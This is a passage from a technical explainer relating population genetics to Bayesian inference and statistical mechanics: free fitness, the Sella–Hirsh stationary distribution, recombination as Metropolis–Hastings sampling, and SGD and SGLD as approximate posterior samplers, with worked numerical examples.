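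The square-root rule applies to a single quantity, such as the share of one type or the average height. Matching a whole distribution of continuous traits is much harder. Borghi (2026), in *Convergence of replicator-mutator particle systems via bounded Wasserstein distance*, analyses a similar scheme in which only some individuals die at each step and copies of others replace them. For d ≥ 3 traits, the bound on the error shrinks only as N^(−1/d), so with ten traits, halving it takes about a thousand times as many individuals. N independent draws from the correct distribution give the same rate, so the difficulty comes from describing a high-dimensional distribution with a finite sample. A real population may therefore track the average of a trait well but represent the full posterior over combinations of traits very poorly.

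### Predicting a changing environment

Czégel and colleagues use these equivalences to argue in *Bayes and Darwin* that the frequencies of types in a population optimally encode the regularities of a random environment and so predict future environments. In their view, this requires neither selection between groups nor any evolved capacity to evolve. In the coin example, the shares after mutation imply a 58% chance that the next toss lands heads, which is the correct probability for someone who knows the contents of the box, the swapping rule and the first result.

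Selection with mutation matches a Bayesian filter only when the mutation probabilities equal the probabilities that the environment swaps regimes. A filter's prediction step models how the world changes, while mutation is copying error, and there is no general reason for the two to agree. If wet and dry regimes alternated strictly from year to year, the right prediction step would turn almost every B offspring into a C and back again a year later. No known mutation process does this. The same requirement appears in continuous time, where Pathiraja and Wacker prove that a replicator–mutator equation converges to the exact filter when its mutation term follows the hidden signal's dynamics.

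Biological mutation rates depend on chemistry, not on how often the climate changes. Iacovacci cites typical error rates of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ per base pair per generation in organisms with intact repair machinery. The enzymes that copy and repair DNA determine these rates, and certain sites mutate 10 to 50 times as often as average because one of their bases is chemically unstable.

A population whose mutations poorly match its environment can still track it, as C's recovery in four years suggests, but "optimally" is too strong a word. Del Moral and Gerber observe that the models in practical filters are typically wrong too, and their bound covers this case. If the assumed transitions and weights are always close to the true ones, the resulting probabilities stay close as well.

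A defender of the stronger claim could reply that selection adjusts mutation itself. The product of mean fitnesses corresponds to the evidence, so an asexual lineage that inherits its own mutation probabilities grows fastest in the long run if those probabilities match the changes in the environment, provided the environment behaves like the hidden Markov model. Akyıldız considers such a nested process and still classes it as tracking. The reply is more plausible for the overall mutation rate than for the direction of mutation. Bacteria under stress can raise their mutation rate ten- to a hundredfold, much as an engineer might widen a filter's predictions after they fail, but the extra mutations are not aimed at the new conditions.

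### Groups and hierarchical inference

Selection between groups also has a Bayesian counterpart. Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, treat "an individual of type i in a group of type j" as a hypothesis with two parts. The share of such individuals in the total population is the joint probability of the two parts, and their fitness, which may depend on both, is the likelihood.

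Suppose cells are either cooperators or cheats and live in two kinds of colony. In either kind, cheats leave 0.4 more offspring than cooperators, but both leave more offspring where cooperators are common.

| Cell and colony | Share before | Fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, colony 1 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.509 |
| Cheat, colony 1 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.164 |
| Cooperator, colony 2 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.036 |
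| Cheat, colony 2 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.291 |

Cooperators fall from 80% to 76% of the first kind of colony and from 20% to 11% of the second. They still rise from 50% to 55% of all cells, because the first kind of colony grows from 50% to 67% of the total. The same arithmetic applies in hierarchical Bayesian inference, where adding up the rows for a colony gives the posterior for that colony, and dividing each row by that sum gives the posterior for the cell within it. If a cell's fitness depended only on its colony, there would be no selection within colonies, and the data would provide no further information about the cell once the colony was known.

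So far this is exact algebra, but Czégel and colleagues also interpret the major transitions in the history of life, such as the joining of single cells into multicellular organisms, as Bayesian model comparison. Statisticians often rank models by their evidence, which corresponds to mean fitness, so a grouping that raises the mean fitness of the units that join it corresponds to a better model. Czégel and colleagues suggest that the depth of life's hierarchy reflects the amount and complexity of the data that evolution has absorbed.

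This second step is much weaker. Evidence penalises needless complexity because each model's probabilities over all possible data must sum to one, but fitness has no such constraint. Higher mean fitness also does not ensure that a group forms or survives, because cheats can still gain within it, as they do in both kinds of colony above. The paper acknowledges that its account of transitions leaves out many details, and it does not model how a collective acquires its own heritable identity.

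In *From Bayes to Darwin*, Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025) use the particle-filter equivalence in the other direction, from inference to evolution. They simulate collectives that reproduce according to how accurately they infer the statistics of a complex environment. Each collective starts as two units that pass noisy information between them for a few cycles. Selection for accuracy gradually produces full Darwinian evolution among the units inside each collective. They propose that a similar process may have produced evolving populations of neural representations in brains.

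### Mutations as natural experiments

Iacovacci bases a different account on the blindness of mutation. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that mutations in bacteria arise before, and independently of, the conditions in which they prove useful. To a first approximation, mutations therefore occur at random, like treatments in a randomised trial, so the parent can serve as the control for its mutant offspring. The two live in the same environment and differ genetically only by the mutation, so the difference in their fitness is the mutation's causal effect.

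The comparison requires assumptions familiar from medical statistics. One individual's mutation must not alter another's fitness. This excludes frequency-dependent selection, although the assumption holds approximately when such selection is weak. Whether an individual has a mutation must also be unrelated to how fit it would be with or without that mutation. Stress-induced mutation violates this condition because the cells that mutate most are already doing badly. Iacovacci's remedy is to compare stressed cells only with each other.

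To apply this to a whole population, let τⱼ be the average fitness of the offspring of type-j parents minus the fitness of type j. Such offspring make up a share xⱼfⱼ/f̄ of the next generation and have an average fitness of fⱼ + τⱼ. Adding up over the types and subtracting the old mean gives

change in f̄ = Var(f)/f̄ + E[f τ]/f̄,

where Var(f) is the variance of fitness among the parents and E denotes the average over them. The first term is the effect of selection and cannot be negative. The second is the effect of mutation.

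In the example, τ is 0 for type A, −0.015 for B and +0.015 for C. The variance of fitness is 0.1225, so selection adds 0.1225/1.05 = 0.117 to the mean. Mutation subtracts 0.005, because it turns B into less fit types more often than it turns C into fitter ones. The mean therefore rises from 1.05 to 1.162. By the end of the fifty wet years, selection adds about 0.015 and mutation subtracts about 0.015, so the mean no longer changes.

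Iacovacci notes that the formula is the Price equation, a general identity for the change in the average of any trait, applied to fitness. The paper's contribution is to give the second term a causal meaning, which lets biologists estimate it from matched parents and offspring. Iacovacci also uses the formula to derive the error threshold, the mutation rate above which selection can no longer preserve the fittest type. But the two terms cancel at every equilibrium, including the one above, where B still makes up 95.6% of the population, so their balance cannot locate the threshold without further information about the fitness landscape.

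A more basic problem with describing selection as the screening of causal effects is that the replicator equation compares each type with the population mean, and the parent matters only as part of that mean. Iacovacci writes that selection retains mutations whose effect on fitness is not negative. But if a B parent in the original population has a mutant offspring with a fitness of 1.2, the mutation's causal effect is −0.3, and the mutant type still gains share at first because the mean is only 1.05. Comparisons with the parent and with the mean agree when nearly everyone has the parent's type, which is the case Iacovacci works out in detail. In a small population, drift can also override either comparison.

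Iacovacci objects that the Bayesian account fails for mutation and finite populations. The objection holds for a single application of Bayes' rule, but it is less convincing for filtering, because the prediction step includes mutation and the particle filter includes drift. Iacovacci's own exact formula is for infinite populations.

The causal account also assumes that fitnesses stay the same from parents to offspring, so it does not address how to track a changing environment, which is the problem filtering solves. In a constant environment, a filter's correct prediction step would include no mutation. Pathiraja and Wacker mention another Bayesian use for mutation in that case, which is to supply the random moves that particle methods need even when the data are fixed, because resampling can only copy hypotheses already in the sample. However, the population can match the posterior only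 if those moves do not disturb the distribution that selection is producing. Ordinary mutation does disturb it. In the wet years, mutation holds type B at 95.6%, whereas selection alone would take it to 100%.

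## Free fitness: population genetics as statistical mechanics

The replicator equation and its extensions follow the shares of types inside one population, while statistical mechanics is suited to describing how likely the whole population is to be in each of its possible states. In 1988, the theoretical biologist Yoh Iwasa showed that in many evolutionary models of this second kind, a quantity keeps rising until the population reaches its stationary distribution. He named it free fitness, after free energy in physics. In *進化で常に増大する自由適応度* ("Free fitness that always increases in evolution"), Iwasa (1991) describes it as log fitness plus entropy and applies it to molecular evolution, quantitative genetics, population genetics and ecological succession. Free fitness is also one of the results whose rediscovery de Vladar and Barton complain about. They count two later versions by physicists,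 both narrower than Iwasa's.

The result follows from a general property of Markov chains. Let p be the current probabilities of the states and π their stationary probabilities. Each step of the chain applies the same random rule to both distributions, which cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the divergence of p from π, Σ p ln(p/π), never rises. Its negative, the average of the index ln π plus the entropy of p, therefore never falls. In this general form the result has little practical use, because anyone who can compute the index already knows the stationary distribution. It becomes useful in models where ln π is a simple function of fitness.

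### One mutation at a time

Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, found such a model. Johannes Berg, Michael Lässig and colleagues had reached the same distribution. Mendez, Fritsche and colleagues (2010) credit both groups in *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations*.

The model is a population of N organisms with one copy of each gene. Mutations are so rare that each one either disappears or reaches fixation before the next arises. So nearly all the time, every member has the same genotype, and evolution is a random walk between genotypes. The probability of a genotype here is the fraction of time that one population spends at it in the long run, or equivalently the fraction of many isolated populations that have it at a given moment.

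The derivation starts with the chance of fixation. Suppose a single mutant appears whose fitness is r times that of everyone else. In the Moran model, where one individual at a time dies and another's offspring takes its place, the mutant's descendants take over with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

For a neutral mutation, this probability becomes 1/N. The reverse mutation has a relative fitness of 1/r, and dividing the forward probability by the backward one gives rᴺ⁻¹. In the Wright–Fisher model, r² replaces r to a good approximation, so the ratio is r to the power 2(N − 1). Haldane, Manhart and Morozov (2013), in *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, write ν for this exponent and use the effective population size, so ν = N_e − 1 in the Moran model and ν = 2(N_e − 1) in the Wright–Fisher model.

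The next ingredient is the neutral distribution, π₀, which gives the long-run probabilities of the genotypes if they all had the same fitness. The model assumes that mutation is reversible, meaning that without selection, changes from a to b would be as frequent as changes from b to a:

π₀(a) × μ(a→b) = π₀(b) × μ(b→a),

where μ is the mutation rate. With selection, the rate of each change is proportional to its mutation rate times its fixation probability. Suppose the flows in the two directions still balance for every pair of genotypes, a condition called detailed balance. Then the ratio of their probabilities must be

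π(b)/π(a) = [π₀(b)/π₀(a)] × (f_b/f_a)^ν.

One distribution satisfies this for all pairs at once:

π(g) = π₀(g) × f(g)^ν / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Since all the flows balance, the distribution is stationary.

For example, suppose b is 0.1% fitter than a, mutation is equally likely in both directions and N_e is 1000 in the Wright–Fisher model. A mutation from a to b reaches fixation with probability 0.0023 and a mutation from b to a with probability 0.0003, compared with 0.001 for a neutral mutation. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 1.001¹⁹⁹⁸, or about 7.4, so the population spends 88% of its time at b. If each individual has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of producing the relevant mutation, the population takes about 430,000 generations on average to move from a to b and about 3.2 million to move back.

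This process is structured like the Metropolis algorithm, which can also operate on the weights of a neural network. Mutation proposes a change, and the population accepts it by fixation or rejects it by loss. With f^ν as the score, Metropolis would accept every move to b and 14% of the moves to a. The population accepts far fewer of both, but the ratio between the two acceptance rates is the same, so it has the same stationary distribution. Rejecting most improvements only slows the population, by a factor of about 430.

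### Fitness against the number of genotypes

Fitness differences affect the odds between genotypes less in a smaller population. At N_e = 100, the odds in favour of b are only 1.2 to 1. Selection is even less effective if the less fit alternative is a phenotype, or observable trait, that many genotypes produce. The last column of the table compares one genotype that is 0.1% fitter with 20 alternatives that all have the same fitness. All 21 would be equally likely under mutation alone.

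| N_e | Odds of the fitter genotype against one rival | Its probability against 20 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 to 1 | 6% |
| 1000 | 7.4 to 1 | 27% |
| 2000 | 54 to 1 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 480 million to 1 | over 99.99% |

At N_e = 1000, the population spends most of its time with the less fit phenotype, although b is more probable than any single alternative. The two phenotypes are equally likely at a population size of about 1500. This is the same trade-off as between the narrow, deep valley and the broad, shallow one in the earlier sampler example.

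*A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution and the population size dependence of the speciation rate* defines a phenotype's sequence entropy as the logarithm of the number of sequences that produce it. This number can differ between phenotypes by much more than twentyfold. Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020), in *From genotypes to organisms*, report that it often varies over many orders of magnitude in computational models of how genotypes produce phenotypes.

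Even a landscape with a single peak has far more genotypes just below the summit than on it. Kinney (2026), in *Mount Fuji’s stubby peak*, studies landscapes in which each position in a DNA or protein sequence contributes independently to fitness. As fitness falls from its maximum, the number of sequences rises very steeply at first and then more slowly. In the standard case with two possible letters at each position, the logarithm of this number grows as the square root of the loss of fitness. Kinney also finds such rounded peaks in models fitted to experiments on a bacterial promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls a gene, and on a protein domain. A finite population on such a landscape is therefore likely to settle somewhat below the peak.

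The neutral distribution also matters when mutation favours some genotypes over others. Mendez and colleagues simulated protein evolution in bacteria whose mutations favour either the DNA letters A and T or G and C. A bias towards A and T makes proteins more water-repellent, which helps them stay folded but also makes them more likely to fold wrongly. The bias that led to the highest fitness was towards A and T in small populations, towards G and C in intermediate ones, and close to even in large ones. They estimated smaller effective population sizes for real bacterial species with extreme compositions in either direction than for species without a bias. This agrees with the model, although species differ in many other ways. The rare-mutation formula also does not apply to the largest populations.

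### The tempered posterior

The distribution π has the form of a tempered posterior, with the neutral distribution as the prior, fitness as the likelihood, and ν as the likelihood's exponent. At N_e = 1000, ν is 1998, so π is equivalent to the posterior after updating on the same evidence 1998 times.

Under pure selection, the exponent was the number of generations and the prior was the population's initial composition. In the Sella–Hirsh model, the exponent depends on population size, and the initial genotype eventually has no effect. The prior is instead the neutral distribution, which mutation would produce without selection. A neutral distribution that favours fit genotypes therefore helps most in small populations, just as a good prior helps most when the data carry little weight.

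Free fitness now has an explicit formula. For any distribution p over genotypes, it is

G(p) = Σ p ln f − (1/ν) Σ p ln(p/π₀).

The first term is average log fitness. The second subtracts the divergence of p from the neutral distribution, with less weight the larger the population. If the neutral distribution is uniform, this is the same as adding the entropy of p divided by ν, up to a constant. Substituting the formula for π gives

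G(p) = (ln Z)/ν − (1/ν) Σ p ln(p/π),

so free fitness is highest when p equals π. It can only rise on the way there, because the divergence from the stationary distribution can only fall.

In the example with N_e = 1000, a has fitness 1 and b has fitness 1.001. If half of all populations are at a and half at b, free fitness is 0.00050. If all are at b, average log fitness is highest, but free fitness is 0.00065. The stationary mixture, with 88% at b and 12% at a, has a free fitness of 0.00072. A collection of populations that all start at b therefore loses average fitness as it approaches equilibrium, while its free fitness rises. In an infinite population, the entropy term vanishes and free fitness equals average log fitness.

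Kinney calls ln Z, the logarithm of the normalising constant, the "free fitness". It equals ν times the maximum of G, up to a constant. In Bayesian terms, ln Z is the log evidence. Statisticians who use variational methods maximise the same expression, ν × G, which they call the evidence lower bound. They search for the best p with an algorithm, while populations reach it by mutation and drift.

### Rare mutations and a fixed environment

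Haldane and colleagues tested the formula's assumptions by simulating the evolution of short DNA sites where proteins called transcription factors bind to switch genes on and off. The sites were ten letters long and the population had 1000 members, so in theory the formula holds only if the mutation rate is well below 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per letter per generation. At low rates the simulations matched the formula. At higher rates several genotypes coexisted, and the formula overestimated the fitness of weakly binding sites. At very high rates the distribution approached the neutral one, because most individuals were new mutants that selection had not yet acted on.

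The simulated populations also took a long time to reach equilibrium, about 4 million generations with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁶. Until then, the initial genotype still influences the distribution, so a biologist who assumes equilibrium will misjudge the strength of selection.

Haldane and colleagues then used the formula in reverse to estimate fitness in yeast. For 12 transcription factors, they compared the distribution of binding-site sequences with the distribution that mutation alone would produce. The logarithm of the ratio gives log fitness, apart from an unknown scale and constant. For all 12 factors, stronger binding meant higher fitness, and the researchers found no penalty for binding too strongly.

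This calculation treats all the sites of one factor as samples from the same distribution, so it requires selection to act on them in the same way. As a check, sites that regulate essential genes were compared with sites that regulate other genes, and their average binding strengths differed significantly for only two of the 25 factors examined.

Yeast only just satisfies the other assumptions. The theory requires the effective population size to be far below a limit that depends on the mutation rate. For yeast, the limit is about 27 million and the estimated size is about 10 million. But only about 1% of the sites should vary within a population, which suggests that the approximation is reasonable. Reaching equilibrium would take about 2 million years, less than the 5 to 10 million since yeast separated from its closest relative. At least one estimate looks wrong, because the fit for a factor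 called RPN4 implies that losing a binding site is close to lethal, yet yeast can survive without the factor itself.

Detailed balance is a further restriction. If mutation tends to turn a into b, b into c and c back into a, the population keeps circulating even without selection. It may still have a stationary distribution, but that distribution is generally not the neutral one times a power of fitness. De Vladar and Barton report that detailed balance usually fails when a gene has more than two variants, when migration or recombination is about as strong as selection, or when fitness is frequency-dependent. Comparisons of related species also show departures from detailed balance, such as long-term changes in the share of G and C in the genome. Iwasa's general argument still holds without detailed balance if the environment is constant, but the index that rises with the entropy is no longer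 simply log fitness.

De Vladar and Barton describe a result that holds even when the environment changes. It uses the fitness flux, which is a variant's fitness advantage times the rate at which the variant spreads. The total flux over time measures how much adaptation has taken place. On average, 2N times the total flux is at least the fall in entropy, which they interpret as the information the population has gained. The two are equal if selection strengthens very gradually, but a sudden change requires more flux for the same gain in information.

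### Is population size an inverse temperature?

In the formula for π, log fitness takes the place of minus the energy and 1/ν takes the place of the temperature. Wright's older formula for gene frequencies, which the background section compared with the Boltzmann distribution, has a similar structure. For a gene with two variants, organisms with two copies of each gene and an equal mutation rate μ in both directions, the probability density of frequency p is proportional to

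W̄²ᴺ × [p(1 − p)]⁴ᴺᵘ⁻¹, with u = μ,

where W̄ is mean fitness. This formula allows both variants to be common at once. When 4Nμ is much smaller than 1, the second factor concentrates the probability near p = 0 and p = 1, and the population again nearly always has a single genotype.

Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, argue that the analogy with thermodynamics unites earlier ideas in a general framework. They illustrate it with a simple model of genetic redundancy and use it to justify an approximation for traits such as height, which depend on many genes. As de Vladar and Barton explain, a biologist who knows only a few averages, such as the mean and variance of a trait, can assume that the gene frequencies have the most spread-out distribution compatible with those averages, with spread measured relative to the distribution under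 drift alone. At equilibrium this gives exactly Wright's distribution, provided the averages are the ones that selection and mutation act on. Away from equilibrium it is an approximation, but they report that it remains remarkably accurate even when the environment changes abruptly.

Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, object to equating population size with inverse temperature. Their stationary distribution includes effective population size and inverse temperature β as separate quantities. In a given environment only their product matters, so β can be set to 1 there. But random changes in the environment also add noise to evolution, as does mutation, which becomes more frequent in stressed organisms. Vanchurin and colleagues therefore define evolutionary temperature as a measure of all the randomness in evolution, of which population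 size is only one source.

The objection is weaker for mutation than for the environment. As long as mutations are rare, their overall rate cancels out of the derivation and affects only how fast the population moves. Once they are common, the distribution changes shape, but this is not equivalent to a rise in temperature. In simulations by Haldane and colleagues, estimates of the strength of selection relative to drift became more variable but showed no clear bias, whereas they should have been too low if mutation simply acted as heat. The estimates that did come out too low were those for the steepness and position of the curve relating fitness to binding energy. The result resembled a hot system, with every genotype close to its neutral probability, only at very high mutation rates.

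Random changes in the environment, such as a drought, can affect all individuals at once. A larger population doesn't average out this kind of noise, so population size alone cannot describe it. A temperature may not describe it either, since a drought also changes which genotypes are fit. Vanchurin and colleagues suggest a test for their version of temperature but do not apply it to data. If a population moves from one equilibrium to another at a different temperature, the log fitness of every genotype should change by the same factor.

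They also state that the Sella–Hirsh model excludes epistasis, in which a mutation's effect on fitness depends on the rest of the genotype. The derivation does not need this restriction, because it compares whole genotypes. *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* gives the result for an arbitrary fitness function and presents it as generalising earlier work in which each position contributed independently. Haldane and colleagues used the formula to conclude that epistasis is common in yeast binding sites.

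### Recombination as a sampling procedure

Sexual reproduction normally destroys detailed balance. *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure* (Poulton, Altenberg and Watkins, 2023) presents a model that restores it by changing how organisms breed. The model also allows frequent mutation, because its state is the complete list of genomes in the population.

Fitness in this model is expected lifetime, so unfit individuals die sooner. When one dies, a newborn replaces it at once. For each gene, the newborn copies a randomly chosen survivor, choosing again for the next gene, so it can have as many parents as it has genes. With a small probability, it receives a mutation drawn from a fixed distribution instead. Fitness has no influence on who breeds. The stationary probability of a population X with genomes g₁ to g_N is then exactly

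P(X) = P_b(X) × f(g₁) × f(g₂) × … × f(g_N) / Z.

The breeding factor P_b is the probability of X without selection and depends only on population size and mutation. Poulton and colleagues compare P_b to a prior, and the product of fitnesses to a likelihood.

If mutation without selection makes zero, one or two copies of a variant equally likely in a population of two individuals with a single gene, each outcome has a prior probability of 1/3. If the variant doubles an individual's lifetime, the products of the two individuals' fitnesses are 1, 2 and 4, so the posterior probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

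The Metropolis algorithm belongs to a broad class of samplers called Metropolis–Hastings. Breeding corresponds to Gibbs sampling, another method in this class, which redraws one part of the state at random, given all the others. The population keeps every newborn at first, but selection reduces the time it spends in states with unfit members because those members soon die.

The correspondence with Bayesian statistics is exact. The same formula gives the posterior in the factorial Dirichlet process, an existing model that infers hidden yes-or-no attributes of N data points. Each genome corresponds to one point's attributes. The data set is unusual because all N points must be identical.

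The prior in the Bayesian model has a fixed strength, so more data eventually overwhelm it, but in the evolutionary model with a constant mutation rate, the prior's strength grows in proportion to the population size N. The influence of fitness grows at the same rate, so even an infinite population remains in a balance between mutation and selection. If mutation is very rare, nearly all populations are uniform, and the product of the fitnesses becomes f(g)ᴺ, which is the Sella–Hirsh form again.

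Poulton and colleagues also write fitness as exp(−βφ), where β sets the strength of selection and φ is a genome's weight, which is low for fit genomes. They show that as β increases, the population's average total weight falls at a rate equal to the variance of the total weight. Populations whose fitness fluctuates most therefore respond most to stronger selection. Kinney derives the same kind of relation for fixed genotypes from the first two derivatives of free fitness, and it holds for any Boltzmann distribution.

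The exact result depends on a form of reproduction that no known animal or plant uses. Earlier two-parent models of long genomes under arbitrary selection lack detailed balance. Even in the many-parent model, the symmetry between past and future applies only to the composition of the population, so an observer who knew each individual's parents could tell the direction of time.

### Mini-batches of environments

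Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, repeat the free-fitness calculation for a population in which every individual independently draws one of several microenvironments each generation, as when antibody-producing cells meet different antigens. They compare the individuals in one microenvironment to a mini-batch of training examples. The comparison is loose, because SGD usually applies one mini-batch at a time to a single set of weights, while here all the microenvironments act at once on different individuals.

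Let f_a be the mean fitness of genotype a across microenvironments and V_a the variance, on a scale where typical fitness is 1. If genotypes differ only slightly in both, the fixation probabilities and the same detailed-balance argument lead to

π(a) ∝ exp[β × (f_a − V_a/N)], with β = 2(N − 1)/(1 + V₀),

where V₀ is the typical variance and mutation alone makes all genotypes equally likely. With no variance, this is the Sella–Hirsh distribution for small fitness differences.

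Variation between microenvironments raises the temperature by a factor of 1 + V₀, because the chance assignment of individuals to microenvironments adds to the randomness of reproduction. At N = 1000 and V₀ = 1, a 0.1% advantage gives a genotype odds of 2.7 to 1 in its favour, compared with 7.4 to 1 in a uniform environment. The variation also penalises genotypes with variable fitness. In a population of 100, a variance 0.1 lower than a rival's offsets a mean fitness 0.001 lower.

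The change in temperature supports Vanchurin and colleagues' view that the number of individuals does not determine the noise by itself. But it has the same form as reducing the population size to N/(1 + V₀), and biologists already use effective population size to account for such corrections. The disagreement is partly about definitions when individuals experience conditions independently, but more substantial when a whole population shares the same good and bad years.

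The penalty on variance is small, and in large populations it almost disappears. But Ferretti and colleagues found a much larger effect in simulations with 128 individuals and genotypes of eight binary positions. Four positions had the same effect in every microenvironment, and the effects of the other four varied. Compared with a population in the average environment, the population with mini-batches contained more generalists, which rely on the constant positions. Its mean fitness was lower, but its fitness also varied less across microenvironments.

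Free fitness predicts the direction of this shift but not its size. At the simulated mutation rate of 0.005 per position, about five new mutations arise each generation, so the population is usually a mixture of genotypes, and the strength of the noise depends on the composition of that mixture. Ferretti and colleagues found that the population could stay for long periods among low-variance genotypes, where the noise was weak, even though none of these was the fittest. They call this a non-equilibrium trap. The population was effectively hotter in some states than in others, whereas a Boltzmann distribution, like Langevin dynamics with constant noise, has one temperature for all states.

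## Gradient descent near a minimum as a sampler

Langevin dynamics describes a particle in a liquid, subject to a steady force and to random kicks from the surrounding molecules. As Singh and Jakob explain, if the force comes from an energy landscape, the particle's position eventually follows the Boltzmann distribution of that energy. For a network's weights and the posterior energy U, that distribution is the posterior, and the update from the background section approximates the motion:

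w ← w − (ε/2) × gradient of U + √ε × ξ.

A quadratic energy with curvature k shows why the two coefficients have to match. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − εk/2, which reduces the variance of w by a fraction of about εk, and the noise then adds ε to the variance. The step size cancels, so the two effects balance when the variance is 1/k, which is the variance of the posterior.

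In the earlier one-weight example, the posterior has mean 2.4 and variance 0.2, so k is 5. With ε = 0.01, each step moves w 2.5% of the way towards 2.4 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The long-run variance is 0.2025, slightly too large because the steps are finite. A Metropolis test after each step would remove this error, and it rejects fewer steps as ε shrinks.

### Adding noise to mini-batch gradients

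Langevin dynamics uses the gradient over all n examples at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced this gradient with a mini-batch estimate and kept the added noise. In their algorithm, SGLD, the added noise has variance ε and the mini-batch noise has variance ε²/4 times that of the estimated gradient, so the mini-batch noise shrinks faster as ε falls. In the one-weight example with mini-batches of two, the mini-batch noise increases the total noise variance by 47% at ε = 0.1, by 4.7% at 0.01 and by 0.5% at 0.001.

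Welling and Teh therefore decrease ε towards zero, slowly enough that the steps can still add up to any distance. At first the mini-batch noise dominates and the algorithm behaves like ordinary SGD. Later the added noise dominates and the algorithm becomes a sampler, with no change to the update rule. But small steps explore the posterior slowly. Welling and Teh estimate that crossing it takes about n/B steps, a full pass through the data.

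They tested it on a model with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks. After 10,000 passes through the data with one example per mini-batch, the samples reproduced the posterior accurately, including the second peak. On a larger problem, with 32,561 examples and 123 input features, accuracy on new data levelled off within one pass. That result shows the algorithm learns quickly, but not that its samples are correct.

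### Sampling with mini-batch noise alone

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), Mandt, Hoffman and Blei dropped the added noise and studied how ordinary SGD with a constant learning rate behaves near a minimum. They had already published the central derivation in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016).

The derivation makes four assumptions. The mini-batch noise is Gaussian with covariance C/B, where C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. C is constant over the region the weights visit. The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion. The average loss is quadratic, with a positive curvature A in every direction. This loss includes the regulariser, so n times the loss is the posterior energy U.

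Under these assumptions, SGD is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which constant noise disturbs a variable and a pull proportional to its distance from a centre brings it back. With one weight, measured from the minimum, a step of SGD is

w ← (1 − ηA) × w − η × noise,

where the noise has variance C/B. In the stationary distribution, the variance is the same before and after a step, so

Var(w) = (1 − ηA)² × Var(w) + η²C/B.

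The solution is

Var(w) = ηC / [BA(2 − ηA)] ≈ ηC/(2BA).

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen et al., 2026) gives the exact form, which is valid whenever ηA is below 2. The approximation is Mandt and colleagues' continuous-time result, which is accurate when ηA is small.

The posterior is proportional to exp(−nAw²/2), so its variance is 1/(nA). The two variances are equal when

η = 2B/(nC).

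The curvature A cancels, so the same learning rate works for steep and shallow minima if the gradient noise is the same. With n = 50,000, B = 100 and C = 1, the rate is 0.004. If A is also 1, both variances are 0.00002, and the exact formula changes the result by only 0.2%.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the variance of SGD would be about 25 times that of the posterior. This is the Boltzmann distribution exp(−U/T) with a temperature of

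T = ηnC/(2B) = 25.

Increasing the batch size to 2,500 would bring T back to 1. Batch size therefore has the same role here as population size in the Sella–Hirsh model. However, a smaller population reduces the influence of fitness without changing the neutral distribution, while a higher learning rate flattens both the likelihood and the prior, because U contains both.

SGD is often run with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. This makes the fluctuations larger without changing their shape. If 90% of each step carries over, their variance is ten times as large, and the matching rate in the example falls to 0.0004.

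### Two directions with different curvature

With several weights, A and C are matrices and the stationary covariance Σ satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (η/B) × C.

If the noise is equally strong in all directions, Σ is proportional to the inverse of A, as in the posterior, and a single learning rate can make Σ match the posterior's covariance. But there is good reason to expect unequal noise. If the data come from the model and n is large, the gradients of single examples vary most in the directions where the loss is steepest, and C equals A. The equation then gives Σ = η/(2B), so SGD spreads out equally in all directions, whatever the shape of the posterior.

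Suppose there are two weights, with A = C = diag(1, 100), and again n = 50,000 and B = 100. The posterior variance is 0.00002 in the shallow direction and 0.0000002 in the steep one, so the standard deviation is ten times smaller in the steep direction. The table gives SGD's variance as a multiple of the posterior variance, using the small-step formula.

| Learning rate | Shallow direction | Steep direction |
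|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.00008 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.00004 | 0.01 | 1 |

The first and last rates each match one direction. Mandt and colleagues recommend the rate that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence of SGD's distribution from the posterior, which is 2B/n divided by the average diagonal entry of C, or about 0.00008 here. This divergence heavily penalises SGD for going where the posterior is nearly zero, so it favours a good fit in the steep direction. If the two distributions are swapped, the divergence is smallest at a rate of about 0.002, which is 25 times higher. When no single rate fits both directions, the best approximation to the posterior therefore depends on the order in which the divergence takes the two distributions.

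A preconditioner, a matrix that replaces the learning rate, can correct this by scaling each direction separately. Mandt and colleagues prove that, under the four assumptions, the preconditioner (2B/n) × C⁻¹ makes the stationary distribution exactly match the posterior. In the example, this gives a learning rate of 0.004 in the shallow direction and 0.00004 in the steep one. For a million weights, however, the full matrix would have a trillion entries.

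Popular optimisers such as AdaGrad and RMSProp use a preconditioner that takes less computation, scaling each weight's step by the inverse square root of that weight's typical squared gradient. If the squared gradient reflects the noise, this corrects only part of the mismatch, because the two rates in the example differ by a factor of ten instead of the required hundred. SGD's variance is then ten times smaller in the steep direction than in the shallow one, whereas the posterior's is a hundred times smaller.

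### Experiments with regression models

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on three data sets. They fitted linear regressions to the ratings of 4,898 wines and to 45,730 measurements of protein structure, and a logistic regression to 245,057 examples of skin and non-skin colours. The observed covariance of SGD's weights closely matched the formula's prediction. The next table gives the divergence of each method's samples from the posterior, so lower is better. The variational method in the last row fits a Gaussian.

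| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
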